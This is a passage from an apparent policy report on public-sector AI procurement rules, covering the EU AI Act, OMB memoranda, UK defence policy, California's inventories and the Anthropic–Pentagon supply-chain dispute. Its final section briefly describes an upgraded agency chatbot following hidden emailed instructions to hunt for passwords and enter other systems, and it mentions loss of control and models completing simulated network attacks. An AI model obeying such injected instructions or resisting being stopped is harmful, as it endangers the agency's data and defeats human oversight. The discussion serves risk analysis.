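The agency needs a data protection impact assessment regardless of the delivery date. It should write the rights assessment at the same time, because the two share much of their material and the rights assessment may become compulsory before launch. If the high-risk duties apply by then, the agency must also send the results to the authority, check that the supplier has registered the model, and register its own use.

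The automatic payment hold needs particular attention because nobody oversees that first decision. The GDPR restricts significant decisions made solely by automated means. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A fraud score that automatically stops a payment seems at least as hard to defend. The safest solution is for an investigator to check each flagged claim before the hold begins.

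Once the model is running, the agency tells claimants that it uses AI to help decide which claims to investigate. Investigators need the power to overrule a score and enough time to read the file first. If monitoring shows that the model wrongly flags one ethnic group far more often, the agency should suspend it and inform the supplier and the authority. Such discrimination may also count as a serious incident under the Act, which the agency would have to report immediately.

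The logs will matter to claimants who appeal. The agency must by law keep the logs for at least six months, but benefit appeals can easily take longer, so it should keep them until the appeal is over, as far as data protection law allows.

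## Do the rules cover defence and intelligence purchases?

The EU, the UK and the US exempt many military and intelligence purchases from their ordinary AI rules. Separate policies apply to these purchases, and a defence ministry can often change its own policy without outside approval. The ordinary rules often still cover armed forces' purchases of payroll software and staff chatbots.

### The EU's exclusion and dual-use products

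The AI Act doesn't apply to AI systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on the purpose, so both private contractors and armies can benefit from it. It doesn't cover policing or border control, however sensitive the work.

Many products serve both soldiers and civilians, and the Act's recitals deal with three such cases:

- If a provider sells a system for both military and civilian purposes, the system must comply with the Act. An army can still use it for defence without taking on a deployer's duties.
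- If an army adapts a civilian system and uses it only for defence, that use falls outside the Act.
- If someone puts a military system to civilian use, even temporarily, the Act applies to that use, and the user must make sure the system complies.

If an army buys software that finds vehicles in drone footage and then lends it to a rescue service during a flood, the rescue service can't rely on the defence exclusion. However, its use of the software may not be high-risk.

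AI used for office work inside a defence ministry is harder to classify. The Act probably covers a tool that ranks applicants for civilian jobs there, because its purpose is recruitment, whoever the employer is. The ministry could argue that all its staff serve national defence. The EU's Court of Justice has held that a government can't escape EU law merely by invoking national security, but that case concerned communications data and an exclusion less explicit than the Act's. The EU has no equivalent set of AI safety duties for systems outside the Act, so buyers depend on national policy, the law of armed conflict and their contract terms.

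### The UK Ministry of Defence's own policy

British defence buyers have a dedicated policy, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. A JSP, or Joint Service Publication, binds the ministry and the armed forces, and applies to suppliers through their contracts.

JSP 936 covers AI from research to disposal, including AI in weapons and in back-office software. It applies the ministry's five ethical principles, which concern the effect on people, human responsibility, understanding, bias and harm, and reliability. Each major part of the ministry needs a senior officer responsible for AI. Project teams must assess ethical and safety risks, keep evidence that the system works as intended, and refer more serious risks to more senior people, sometimes ministers. These requirements are more demanding than the civilian guidance,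 which mostly leaves such steps to the buyer. But the ministry checks its own compliance, and outsiders see little of the evidence.

The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) also applies to the Ministry of Defence, but officials can withhold details that would harm defence or national security. The intelligence agencies MI5, MI6 and GCHQ do not have to publish ATRS records, because they are outside the Freedom of Information Act. The Procurement Act 2023 does not cover their purchases either.

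If the ministry bought the Purchase C chatbot to answer questions about leave and expenses, JSP 936 would apply from the start, but an ATRS record would probably be required only after the upgrade.

### What makes a system a national security system in the US

OMB's M-25-22 exempts intelligence agencies, even when they buy ordinary office software. OMB also excludes AI that is a component of a national security system, whichever agency buys it.

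US law defines national security systems as information systems used for intelligence work, for codes that protect national security, for commanding troops, or in equipment built into weapons. The definition also covers systems critical to a military or intelligence mission, but not routine business software such as payroll, logistics and personnel systems. It includes systems that must follow special procedures because they hold classified information.

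The Defense Department as a whole is therefore not exempt, though some intelligence agencies are part of it. If the department bought the fraud model in Purchase B for a benefit paid to military families, the testing, impact assessment and appeals in M-25-21 would apply, as would the purchasing steps in M-25-22. If it bought the office suite in Purchase A for an unclassified personnel office, it would have to request the four documents in M-26-04. It would not have to request them if it installed the same suite on a classified network, even if staff used it to write the same letters.

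M-25-21 exempts the Defense Department from the public inventory of AI uses, so outsiders can't check which systems it considers high-impact, even among its ordinary ones.

### What applies to the excluded American systems

The most specific policy is the 2023 version of Defense Department Directive 3000.09, which requires autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't ban such weapons or require a person to approve every strike. Senior officials must review many of them before development and again before the military fields them, but the department can waive the review when the military need is urgent.

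In October 2024, the Biden administration published a framework for national security uses of AI. It prohibited some uses, such as removing people from decisions to launch nuclear weapons, and required risk assessments and tests for others. President Trump ordered a review of Biden's AI policies in January 2025, and it is unclear how closely agencies still follow the framework.

Congress has paid more attention to theft and tampering. The defence authorisation act for 2026 directs the defence department to add security requirements for AI suppliers to its contracting rules and to remove products made by the Chinese developer DeepSeek from its systems. These rules can stop a hostile state from stealing or tampering with a model, but they do much less to prevent a secure model from selecting the wrong target.

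On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Department of Defense, which the administration now calls the Department of War. According to Lawfare, the strategy directed that all the department's AI contracts include standard "any lawful use" language. This language stops vendors from forbidding uses that the law permits.

### The two limits Anthropic wanted to keep

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, refused to accept the term. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the most detailed account of what followed. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The department had given Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

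Anthropic's policy for defence users was already looser than its commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Both limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see the department's prompts or enforce the policy through software.

In autumn 2025, the two sides began discussing a new deployment on the department's GenAI.mil platform. The department wanted permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how serious a mistake could be. In surveillance, Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended, and Anthropic thought existing law hadn't anticipated what AI makes possible.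 The company also said that dropping the limits would contradict its values. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

Hegseth objected to a company having any say over military decisions. At a meeting on 24 February, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department.

His officials also doubted that Anthropic would stay out of operations. Under Secretary Emil Michael said that at a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders told the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic presumably meant to offer flexibility, but an officer mid-operation could reasonably see this as asking a supplier for permission. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation.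 According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a news account of the later appeal, media reports in the court record linked this to the January raid that captured Venezuela's president. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department the company did not object to that use.

### From ultimatum to ban

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, the department would label it a supply chain risk and stop it working with other agencies, or Hegseth might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

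Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do business with the company, even on work unrelated to defence. GSA suspended Anthropic's models on its AI platform, and the Treasury, the State Department and others began cutting off access.

In early March, the department formally excluded Anthropic under two laws and ordered staff to remove its products within 180 days. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the determination, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here." On 6 March, GSA published its first draft AI clause, which would give civilian agencies a similar right to "any lawful" use.

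### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because Congress had assigned challenges under one of the laws to a particular appeal court.

| | Section 3252 of title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | Also "manipulate" a product |
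| Which court decided | Federal district court in northern California | Federal appeal court for the D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Unlawful (27 August 2026) | Lawful, by two votes to one (25 September 2026) |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, which is protected by the First Amendment, without first giving the company a chance to respond. She also held that Anthropic didn't meet the definition in section 3252.

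Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a battle. But a deployed Claude model doesn't change, and Anthropic can't access it to alter it or shut it down. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version. The department and its cloud providers test each new model before using it, and the record contained no explanation of why those tests would miss the problem. The government also conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its only remaining argument was that it distrusted the company. Lin found this distrust hard to believe, since officials had kept negotiating and were discussing how to use Anthropic's newer model, Mythos.

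The D.C. Circuit judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao reached the opposite result under the broader law. As Bot Mutiny reports, they held that the risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and the department can't keep using old versions forever. Even a company with good motives could therefore "manipulate" the product to deny the department some of its functions. The majority agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech, but found that the department had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term. It considered any failure to give advance notice harmless, because Anthropic had since made its case and lost.

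Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The law lists "manipulate" alongside sabotage and malicious functions, so Henderson read the word as requiring deception or intentional subversion, and an open refusal to sign a contract term is neither. Henderson also warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the department's demands or risk the same label.

Henderson's reading seems better. Every developer shapes its models through training, and much of that training teaches them to refuse dangerous requests. If this counts as manipulation, the law gives the department grounds to exclude almost any AI developer, though in practice developers that won't sign will be the ones at risk.

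The department has a good argument for doing more than buying from another vendor. Contractors build models into larger systems, so a restriction the department refused in its own contract could still reach it through a subcontract. Joel Thayer makes a related point in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with the president. He argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when the vendor of a critical system reserves control over lawful military uses. These concerns could justify keeping Claude out of particular weapons and command systems, but they can't justify Hegseth's announcement, which would bar even a military caterer from using Claude to do its accounts.

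### The position in December 2026

The exclusion under the 2018 law is still in force. By September, the department was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models before the end of October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (petition quoted in Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The case was still open in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's court case database (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive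 Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

Civilian agencies, by contrast, can buy Claude again because Lin ruled against the president's directive and the measures that several agencies took to carry it out. They can also lawfully end their contracts with Anthropic or choose another supplier.

Defence contractors have less certainty. During the California case, the Justice Department said the section 3252 designation wouldn't stop them using Claude for work unrelated to defence, or even as a general tool for writing national security software, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. But those assurances concerned the designation that Lin later struck down, so contractors would be unwise to assume they also apply to the exclusion still in force.

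### Contract terms that loosen safeguards

OMB's purchasing memorandum and the EU's model clauses use contracts to require tests, documents and human oversight. The Defense Department used contracts to remove limits, without new legislation. A buyer with enough money and few rivals can do the same with any vendor that depends on its business.

The effect is greatest where the ordinary AI rules don't apply. If the department put an LLM into a system that selects targets, M-25-21 would require no impact assessment, because the LLM would be part of a national security system. Without the vendor's limits, the remaining restraints would be general law and the department's own policies, chiefly Directive 3000.09, which the department can rewrite.

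There is a reasonable case for letting the buyer decide, because voters can remove a government but have no say over a company's usage policy. Vendors' safeguards also sometimes block legitimate work. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic had to work with the agency to fix the problem. But the vendor usually knows much better than the buyer where its model fails, so a buyer whose contract removes every limit also loses the warning those limits provide.

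The two sides could have agreed that the vendor would state which uses its tests didn't support, and that a named official would have to sign off on any such use, with the evidence on file. This would keep the decision with the government without hiding the risk. It would address much of Anthropic's concern about autonomous warfare, which was mainly about whether Claude was good enough. It would help less with surveillance, because Anthropic also feared that existing law permits too much.

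## Can a vendor avoid the rules by relabelling a product?

Relabelling means describing, bundling or configuring a product so that it falls outside a rule that would otherwise cover what it does. Changing the name alone rarely avoids a rule, because most of the American, British and European rules depend on how the software works or what it does. But officials usually learn those facts from the vendor, so a misleading description can still work, even if a court would reject it.

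| Route | Rules most exposed | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Calling AI "analytics" or "automation" | M-25-21; EU AI Act | OMB counts all machine learning, however simple; the European Commission counts fraud detectors trained on labelled data |
| Bundling AI in a common commercial product | M-25-22 | M-26-04 and GSA's clause cover LLMs inside other software |
| Calling a decisive score "decision support" | M-25-21, as OPM reads it; UK rules on automated decisions | Under M-25-21, human oversight doesn't settle the question; the UK's ATRS covers tools that only assist |
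| Claiming a narrow or preparatory task | EU AI Act, Article 6(3) | No exemption for profiling; the provider must document and register its claim |
| Adding AI after the award | M-25-22; UK Note 017 | M-25-21 still governs high-impact use; EU providers must reclassify a system if its purpose changes |
| Leaving AI inside a contractor's own work | M-25-22; M-26-04 | The exclusion ends if the contract requires AI; the EU Act can apply to the contractor as a deployer |
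| Using pilots, free offers or small purchases | M-25-21; US city rules; UK purchases without a tender | A Chief AI Officer must certify federal pilots; the EU Act has no minimum contract value |

### Renaming or bundling the technology

Vendors called trained models "predictive analytics" long before anyone wrote AI purchasing rules, so using the term doesn't show that a vendor is trying to avoid them. The term also does little to help a vendor avoid M-25-21, which counts software as AI if it learned from data. "Automation" is a more useful label, because OMB's example of excluded software is robotic process automation. If a vendor adds a trained document reader to such a product and keeps the old brochure, the description still fits most of the product, and an official who doesn't ask about each component will probably decide that none of it is AI.

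In the EU, the supplier of a simple fraud score could argue, perhaps sincerely, that it is not AI, citing the Commission's remarks on regression. Relabelling helps a vendor less in Britain, because the ATRS covers statistical models and complex algorithms whether or not they are called AI.

Bundling mainly exploits the US two-part test for common commercial products. It no longer works well for LLMs but still works for other models. If a widely sold personnel package includes a feature that ranks job applicants, M-25-22 may exclude the package, and neither of the LLM rules applies to a ranking model that generates no text. In that case, nobody would have to test the feature before the purchase.

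### Playing down the software's role

The label "decision support" appeals to vendors because it is often accurate. A person does look at the score, though the vendor can't know how carefully. The label can help a US federal agency that relies on OPM's reading of M-25-21, or a British department that wants to avoid the rules on automated decisions. It has no effect under the EU's draft guidelines.

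A buyer can test the claim by asking what happens if the reviewer does nothing. With the fraud model in Purchase B, the payment still stops. The buyer can also check how often reviewers overrule the score. If they almost never do, either the model is very accurate or the reviewers are accepting its scores without really checking them.

Only the EU allows a provider to exempt a listed system by claiming that it performs a narrow or preparatory task. A provider could abuse this by describing a tool that recommends refusals as one that "organises files", though even an honest provider may be unsure which tasks the Commission would accept as narrow or preparatory.

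### Bringing AI in outside the original purchase

Software companies often send the same update to all their customers, so vendors that add AI after the award usually aren't trying to avoid a rule. The effect on the buyer is the same either way, and neither M-25-22 nor Britain's Note 017 requires vendors to give notice. GSA's clause requires notice only when a change makes the LLM worse, so a vendor might not have to report a new feature that staff could use to decide claims.

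A vendor can also sell a service instead of a product. A firm hired for "claims review" can choose to sort the files with its own model. M-25-22 excludes AI that a contractor uses at its own option. OMB expects such use to become more common and tells agencies to be alert to the risks of "unsolicited" AI, but lets them decide when to require disclosure. M-25-21 arguably still applies, since the firm is sorting claims on the agency's behalf, but the agency may not know there is a model to assess.

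EU rules are harder to avoid this way because a firm that uses a high-risk system under its own authority has a deployer's duties, regardless of the contract's label for the work. British buyers can use the optional delivery question in Note 017 to ask about AI in services.

### How AI reaches US cities without review

A product can also avoid review without any misleading description. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024) found this in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, for which they interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024. They also read the cities' purchasing handbooks, AI policies and contract templates that they could get. All seven cities were already using AI from outside suppliers, and five could not develop their own.

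A full purchase in these cities involved a call for proposals, scoring by a committee and a negotiated contract. Cities often acquired AI through a shorter process. Employees could buy cheap subscriptions with a government card, and could start using free tools without telling anyone. Companies, foundations and universities donated some AI. Cities also "piggybacked" on contracts that other governments had signed, often without renegotiating the terms.

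One procurement director said spending thresholds are meant to sort purchases by risk, using price as the measure. Price is a sensible measure for office furniture but much less so for AI, because a free tool can do as much harm as an expensive one. An IT director described an employee who used a free transcription tool that could have shared residents' information with the vendor. Palantir donated predictive policing software to New Orleans as a "philanthropic gift".

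None of these vendors had to hide the AI. A company could deliberately price its product just below a threshold, but the product would look the same as ordinary cheap software. The study can't show how common either is, because the researchers recruited participants through personal contacts, mostly in larger cities, and didn't interview vendors.

Three of the cities had set up AI reviews outside the normal purchasing process. These reviews can cover free and cheap tools, but only if someone reports them. An employee of one city was fairly confident of identifying every AI system because all purchases went through one online procurement system. Another city required a contract even for donations. Most of the cities had less centralised processes.

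### Evasion, honest mistakes and paperwork

A wrong label can have three causes. A vendor may deceive the buyer by saying that its software runs on fixed rules when it knows the software learned from data. In the US, a company that knowingly makes a false statement to get paid can owe triple damages under the False Claims Act. A vendor may also read an unclear definition in its own favour without lying. Or the agency may prefer the label that creates less work, as when a federal official rebuts the presumption that a system is high-impact instead of carrying out seven safety practices.

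Most of the published evidence concerns agencies rather than vendors. The federal audits found systems missing from public inventories, but they don't show that a vendor renamed a product to escape a purchasing rule. There are few publicly proven cases of relabelling, but that is weak evidence that it rarely happens, because auditors compared lists of known systems, and a product that passed as ordinary software wouldn't be on them.

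Vendors often have a stronger incentive to exaggerate their use of AI than to hide it. Johnson and colleagues point out that many products now marketed as AI resemble the data-mining software of the 1990s. In November 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission accused Evolv, which sells AI weapons scanners to schools, of overstating what its scanners could detect. Evolv settled and had to let some schools cancel their contracts.

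A company might advertise software as "AI-powered" to a department head but describe it as "analytics" on the compliance form. Officials can easily catch this by comparing the form with the sales material.

### California's count rises from zero to six

California offers some of the clearest evidence of misclassification because it has taken the same inventory twice under one law. The law defines the automated decision systems it covers mainly by function. Software qualifies if it is derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI, and issues a score, classification or recommendation that assists or replaces human judgment and materially affects people. A system is high-risk if the decision it assists or makes has a legal or similarly significant effect. The law excludes spam filters, firewalls, calculators, databases and a few other tools.

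For the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025), officials asked 204 state agencies about their high-risk systems. Of these, 198 replied, and none reported any. A year later, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026) listed six in use, one in development and one that a university had abandoned. The six were:

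- COMPAS, which scores prisoners' needs and helps to set their rehabilitation plans
- a score that predicts whether someone will be arrested for a felony within three years of release
- a parole tool that recommends sanctions and whether to discharge someone
- two university tools, one for monitoring exams and one for detecting AI-written work
- a Thomson Reuters product that looks for fraud in unemployment claims

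Some of these systems had been in use for years. The journalist Khari Johnson reports in *California Admits Using High-Risk AI* that the prison service had used COMPAS for at least a decade, and that a fraud detection system at the employment department paused benefits for 600,000 people at the end of 2020.

COMPAS is one of the best-known risk tools in the country, so the vendor could hardly have hidden it. The agencies failed to report it, but neither inventory shows whether they misread the definition or wanted to avoid the paperwork.

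The technology department attributes the higher count to more thorough questioning, but it describes interviewing only agencies that had reported a system. Those interviews could confirm or remove an entry, but they could hardly reveal systems at the roughly 165 agencies that answered and reported none, so the true number may well be higher.

### How California makes vendors disclose AI

California's purchasing rules are separate from the inventory and cover only generative AI (GenAI), which produces text, images, audio or video. In its original guidelines, the California Department of Technology (2024) called a purchase intentional if the agency set out to buy GenAI, and incidental if the agency mainly wanted something else and GenAI was a component. A state official told StateScoop that the state considered AI built into everyday software "just a work productivity tool".

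According to Fox Rothschild's *GenAI and Public Sector Procurement in California* (2024), a law firm's summary, agencies making incidental purchases still had to make an executive responsible for monitoring the GenAI, attend training and review their staff policies. For intentional purchases, they also had to identify a business need beforehand. The office suite in Purchase A would have been incidental but not exempt, which is an improvement on M-25-22. However, the distinction depended on what the buyer wanted, not on what the AI could do to people. GenAI that drafts benefit refusals inside a larger case-management system would be incidental, while a stand-alone tool for writing press releases would be intentional.

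At first, bidders also had to fill in the California Department of General Services' *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Reporting and Factsheet*. The form asked whether they or their subcontractors would use or offer GenAI. Anyone who answered "no" could go straight to the signature.

California abolished the form in 2025, according to the California Department of General Services' *Updated Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Procurement Requirements* (2025). Officials now put a fixed disclosure clause in every written solicitation. Bidders must notify the state if they will deliver GenAI or use it for work that "materially impacts" a state system, the risk to the state or the performance of the contract. Under the department's *Chapter 2300*, this requirement applies at any contract value, and bidders who fail to disclose may be disqualified.

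The disadvantage of the new clause is that a bidder can conceal GenAI by saying nothing, whereas under the old form it had to sign a false answer. When a bidder discloses nothing, the official can't tell whether the bidder has no GenAI, overlooked some or decided that the effect wasn't material.

The clause does cover GenAI that the contractor uses in its own work. The California State Administrative Manual's *Artificial Intelligence Introduction* lists writing source code, examining non-public data and drafting reports that no person reviews as examples of material use. The supplier of the eligibility calculator in Purchase D would have to tell the state if it used GenAI to write the code, even though the finished calculator isn't AI. M-25-22 doesn't automatically require this disclosure.

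Disclosure leads to further checks. Before the award, the agency normally has to rate the risk as low, moderate or high and send its assessment to the state technology department. It must also consult the department about moderate and high risks. State executive agencies must run early trials in an isolated environment on public data, so they can't test GenAI on real claims in these trials. Contract managers must watch for unreported GenAI, and officials must add the disclosure terms when they amend older contracts. In Purchase C, the agency would therefore have to reconsider the risk when the chatbot gained new powers.

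The biggest gap is that the GenAI purchasing rules cover only generative AI. According to the California Department of Technology's *GenAI toolkit*, machine learning and decision support are not GenAI on their own. Purchase B would probably belong in the high-risk inventory, but the inventory law doesn't require anyone to test the model before buying it, and the GenAI purchasing rules don't apply to a model that only produces scores.

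California's GenAI rules have changed little in 2026. The State of California's current guidance, *Procurement process for GenAI*, sorts purchases by when the GenAI is identified: before the solicitation, in a bid or during the contract. All three cases lead to a risk assessment, so this is more useful than sorting by the buyer's intention. But the guidance still mentions the abolished factsheet, which could confuse bidders.

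California's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026), signed on 30 March, asked officials to recommend, by 28 July, new certifications in which vendors would attest to their safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and civil rights violations. The state doesn't appear to have published the recommendations. The certifications could give buyers useful information about a company, but wouldn't necessarily establish whether a particular product contains AI. The order also doesn't direct agencies to re-examine existing contracts, according to Akin Gump's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026).

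### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Routes it mainly closes | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Definition based on function | "Analytics", bundling and "decision support" | Systems that nobody reports |
| Mandatory vendor disclosure | Bundling and AI in a contractor's own work | False or careless answers; tools that staff obtain without a contract |
| Notice of new features | AI added after the award | New uses that the agency introduces itself |
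| Independent review of exemptions | "Decision support", narrow tasks and pilots | Products that never reach the reviewer |

California's inventory law uses a functional definition, which limits what a vendor can gain by relabelling a product. Calling it "analytics" gains nothing, because the law names data analytics, and calling it "decision support" doesn't help much, because the law covers software that assists a decision. Prison staff can override COMPAS and are taught never to rely on its score alone, and employees review all the output of the unemployment fraud tool, yet both systems are in the inventory. A federal agency using OPM's test might have classified either of them as not high-impact.

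Even so, officials can narrow a functional definition when they apply it. In follow-up interviews, the California Department of Technology asked whether a system's output led to an immediate decision or was part of a broader review. The law doesn't make this distinction, so asking about it could bring back the "decision support" exemption. The state's rehabilitation department also withdrew a system called Case Services Data Analytics and Modeling, saying it only compiled data. The technology department agreed. Both departments may be right, but outsiders can't confirm this from the inventory's short explanation.

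Independent review works best when the reviewer is outside the buying agency. EU market surveillance authorities and California's technology department both are, although each California agency makes the final decision about its own inventory. A federal Chief AI Officer works inside the buying agency. Reviewers could catch more wrong labels by checking a random sample of exempt products, comparing the vendor's claims with its advertising and with how staff use the software.

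Disclosure should come first, because reviewers can't check a product they don't know about. The best questions avoid the label "AI". A buyer could ask whether any component learned from data or generates content, what its output affects, and whether the vendor can switch on new functions remotely. The bidder should have to sign its answers, including any "no". Free tools and tools bought by card need a separate rule, such as a ban on using them with government data until someone has registered them.

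### What a wider definition costs

A definition wide enough to defeat relabelling will also cover harmless software. Agencies reported 15 systems for California's second inventory, but six agencies later withdrew seven that turned out not to belong on it. One was a cybersecurity tool, and another was a camera system whose automated decision features were switched off. Two were transport tools that informed research and made no decisions about individuals.

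The mistakes caused little work in this case, because each agency only had to reconsider its answer and write a short explanation. They would have caused far more if reporting a system had automatically required an impact assessment, independent testing and an appeals process. Small suppliers might then stop bidding, and officials would have a stronger reason to describe AI systems as databases.

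It therefore makes sense to use a wide definition for the initial questions and reserve the expensive duties for software that can seriously affect people. Purchase D, the housing calculator, is a good test of where to draw that line. One of the seven systems California removed was a health agency's funding portal, partly because it used no machine learning, statistics or data analytics to determine eligibility. The same reasoning would exclude the calculator. Bringing all fixed-rule software into the AI rules would add thousands of payroll programs and parking-fine calculators for very little benefit. A narrower duty to test any program that automatically refuses people money would cover the housing calculator without requiring anyone to decide whether it is AI.

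## Can these rules reach the capabilities of frontier models?

Most duties in the American, British and European rules depend on how a public body uses a product, but some of the gravest risks from frontier models depend on what the model can do. A model that can break into computer networks has that ability even when a public body uses it to answer questions about annual leave. The same is true of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, or one that might act against its users' wishes and resist attempts to stop it (often called loss of control).

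Purchasing rules reach these capabilities only indirectly, through documents, testing rights and change notices that mostly serve other purposes. Laws in the EU and California target the models themselves, but they place duties on developers and give public buyers few rights.

### The chatbot before and after its upgrade

Rules based on how a system is used impose few duties for the staff chatbot in Purchase C during its first year. But the vendor built it on a frontier model, and some frontier models are now good at attacking computers.

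The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government's testing body, measures this skill with a simulated network called "The Last Ones", in which a full attack takes 32 steps. According to *How good is Mythos?*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, in at least one of ten attempts. Anthropic also reports that the model completed a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours. Such simulations include outdated software and reused passwords, so success in them shows less about the danger to well-defended networks than to neglected ones, which many public bodies have.

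The agency's staff probably couldn't use the chatbot this way, because developers train models to refuse such requests and filter out many of them. The agency depends on those safeguards, but the duties based on its harmless use of the chatbot don't require it to check them.

A year later, the agency connects the chatbot to its case files and email. The model's skills are the same, but an outsider can now email the agency hidden instructions that the chatbot might follow. A weak model might send a foolish reply, while one skilled at attacks could search the files for passwords and use them to enter other systems. The danger comes from capability and access together, so a rule based only on the office task misses much of it.

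M-25-21 would apply if the upgraded agent closed claims. It fits much less well if the agent starts probing the agency's own network, since nobody asked for that output or relied on it. General security rules help here because US agencies must authorise an information system before they use it, and the review covers areas such as access rights, encryption and logs. A careful reviewer could restrict the agent to the case system, but would not normally test what the model could do with the access it has.

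### How close the purchasing rules come

None of the main purchasing rules becomes stricter as a model becomes more capable. The requirements in M-25-21 depend on how the AI is used, and those in the UK's June 2026 note on national security depend partly on spending. M-26-04 and GSA's clause depend on whether the product contains an LLM, which is a very crude guide to capability because a small LLM that runs on a phone meets the definition as easily as the most capable one. Some agencies may have written capability conditions into their own contracts, but these general rules don't require that.

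Officials could still use parts of these rules for this purpose. The most promising part is the model card that agencies must request under M-26-04, since large developers often include tests of whether the model can help with cyberattacks and weapons. In a footnote, M-26-04 lets agencies use the vendor's disclosures more broadly to compare offers, if the solicitation includes relevant evaluation factors. An agency could therefore announce that it will score evidence about dangerous capabilities and safeguards, and favor bids that score better. This needs no new law, but few buyers are likely to notice the option because it appears in a footnote to a memorandum about political bias.

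The weakness of model cards is that developers choose what to test and publish. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, has seen both published and unpublished evidence. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the report "relies substantially on non-public evidence". Anthropic later gave METR extensive access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and explain which ones depended on redacted evidence. A purchasing official who has only a model card has far less information than METR did.

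GSA's testing right is stronger in principle, because an agency could use it to check whether the chatbot will help with an attack. But few agencies employ people who can run such tests well, and testers with access only to the finished product may measure its filters instead of the underlying model. The clause also sets no score at which the agency must act, so someone has to decide when a score is bad enough to suspend the chatbot.

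The change notice works least well, because it covers only changes for the worse. If a new version is much better at finding security flaws and its safeguards stay the same, the contractor may owe no notice, even though a rule about dangerous capabilities most needs to cover this kind of change. Vought tells agencies to consider requiring updated disclosures when a vendor adds enhancements or features to an LLM. An agency that wants to hear about new abilities should write that requirement into the contract.

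### Laws that apply to the model itself

The EU AI Act places separate duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, whether or not any customer uses the model for something high-risk. Since 2 August 2025, providers of new models have had to keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build it into their own systems, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of these duties.

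The Act places heavier duties on providers of models with systemic risk, its term for large-scale risks from the most capable models. Providers must evaluate these models, including by trying to provoke harmful behavior. They must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, but a provider can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below that figure as having systemic risk, based on factors such as its abilities and number of users.

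In July 2025, the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that explains how providers can meet these duties. Its safety chapter names four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Providers that sign the chapter decide in advance how much risk they will accept, test the model against those limits and send a report to the EU's AI Office around the model's release. Meta declined to sign in 2025, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act.

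In Purchase C, very little of this evidence reaches the ministry. The frontier developer gives information to the AI Office and to the vendor that built the chatbot. The ministry is the vendor's customer, so it has to ask for the same information in the contract. Adapting the chatbot is unlikely to make the ministry a model provider, because under Commission guidelines that generally happens only when the new training uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

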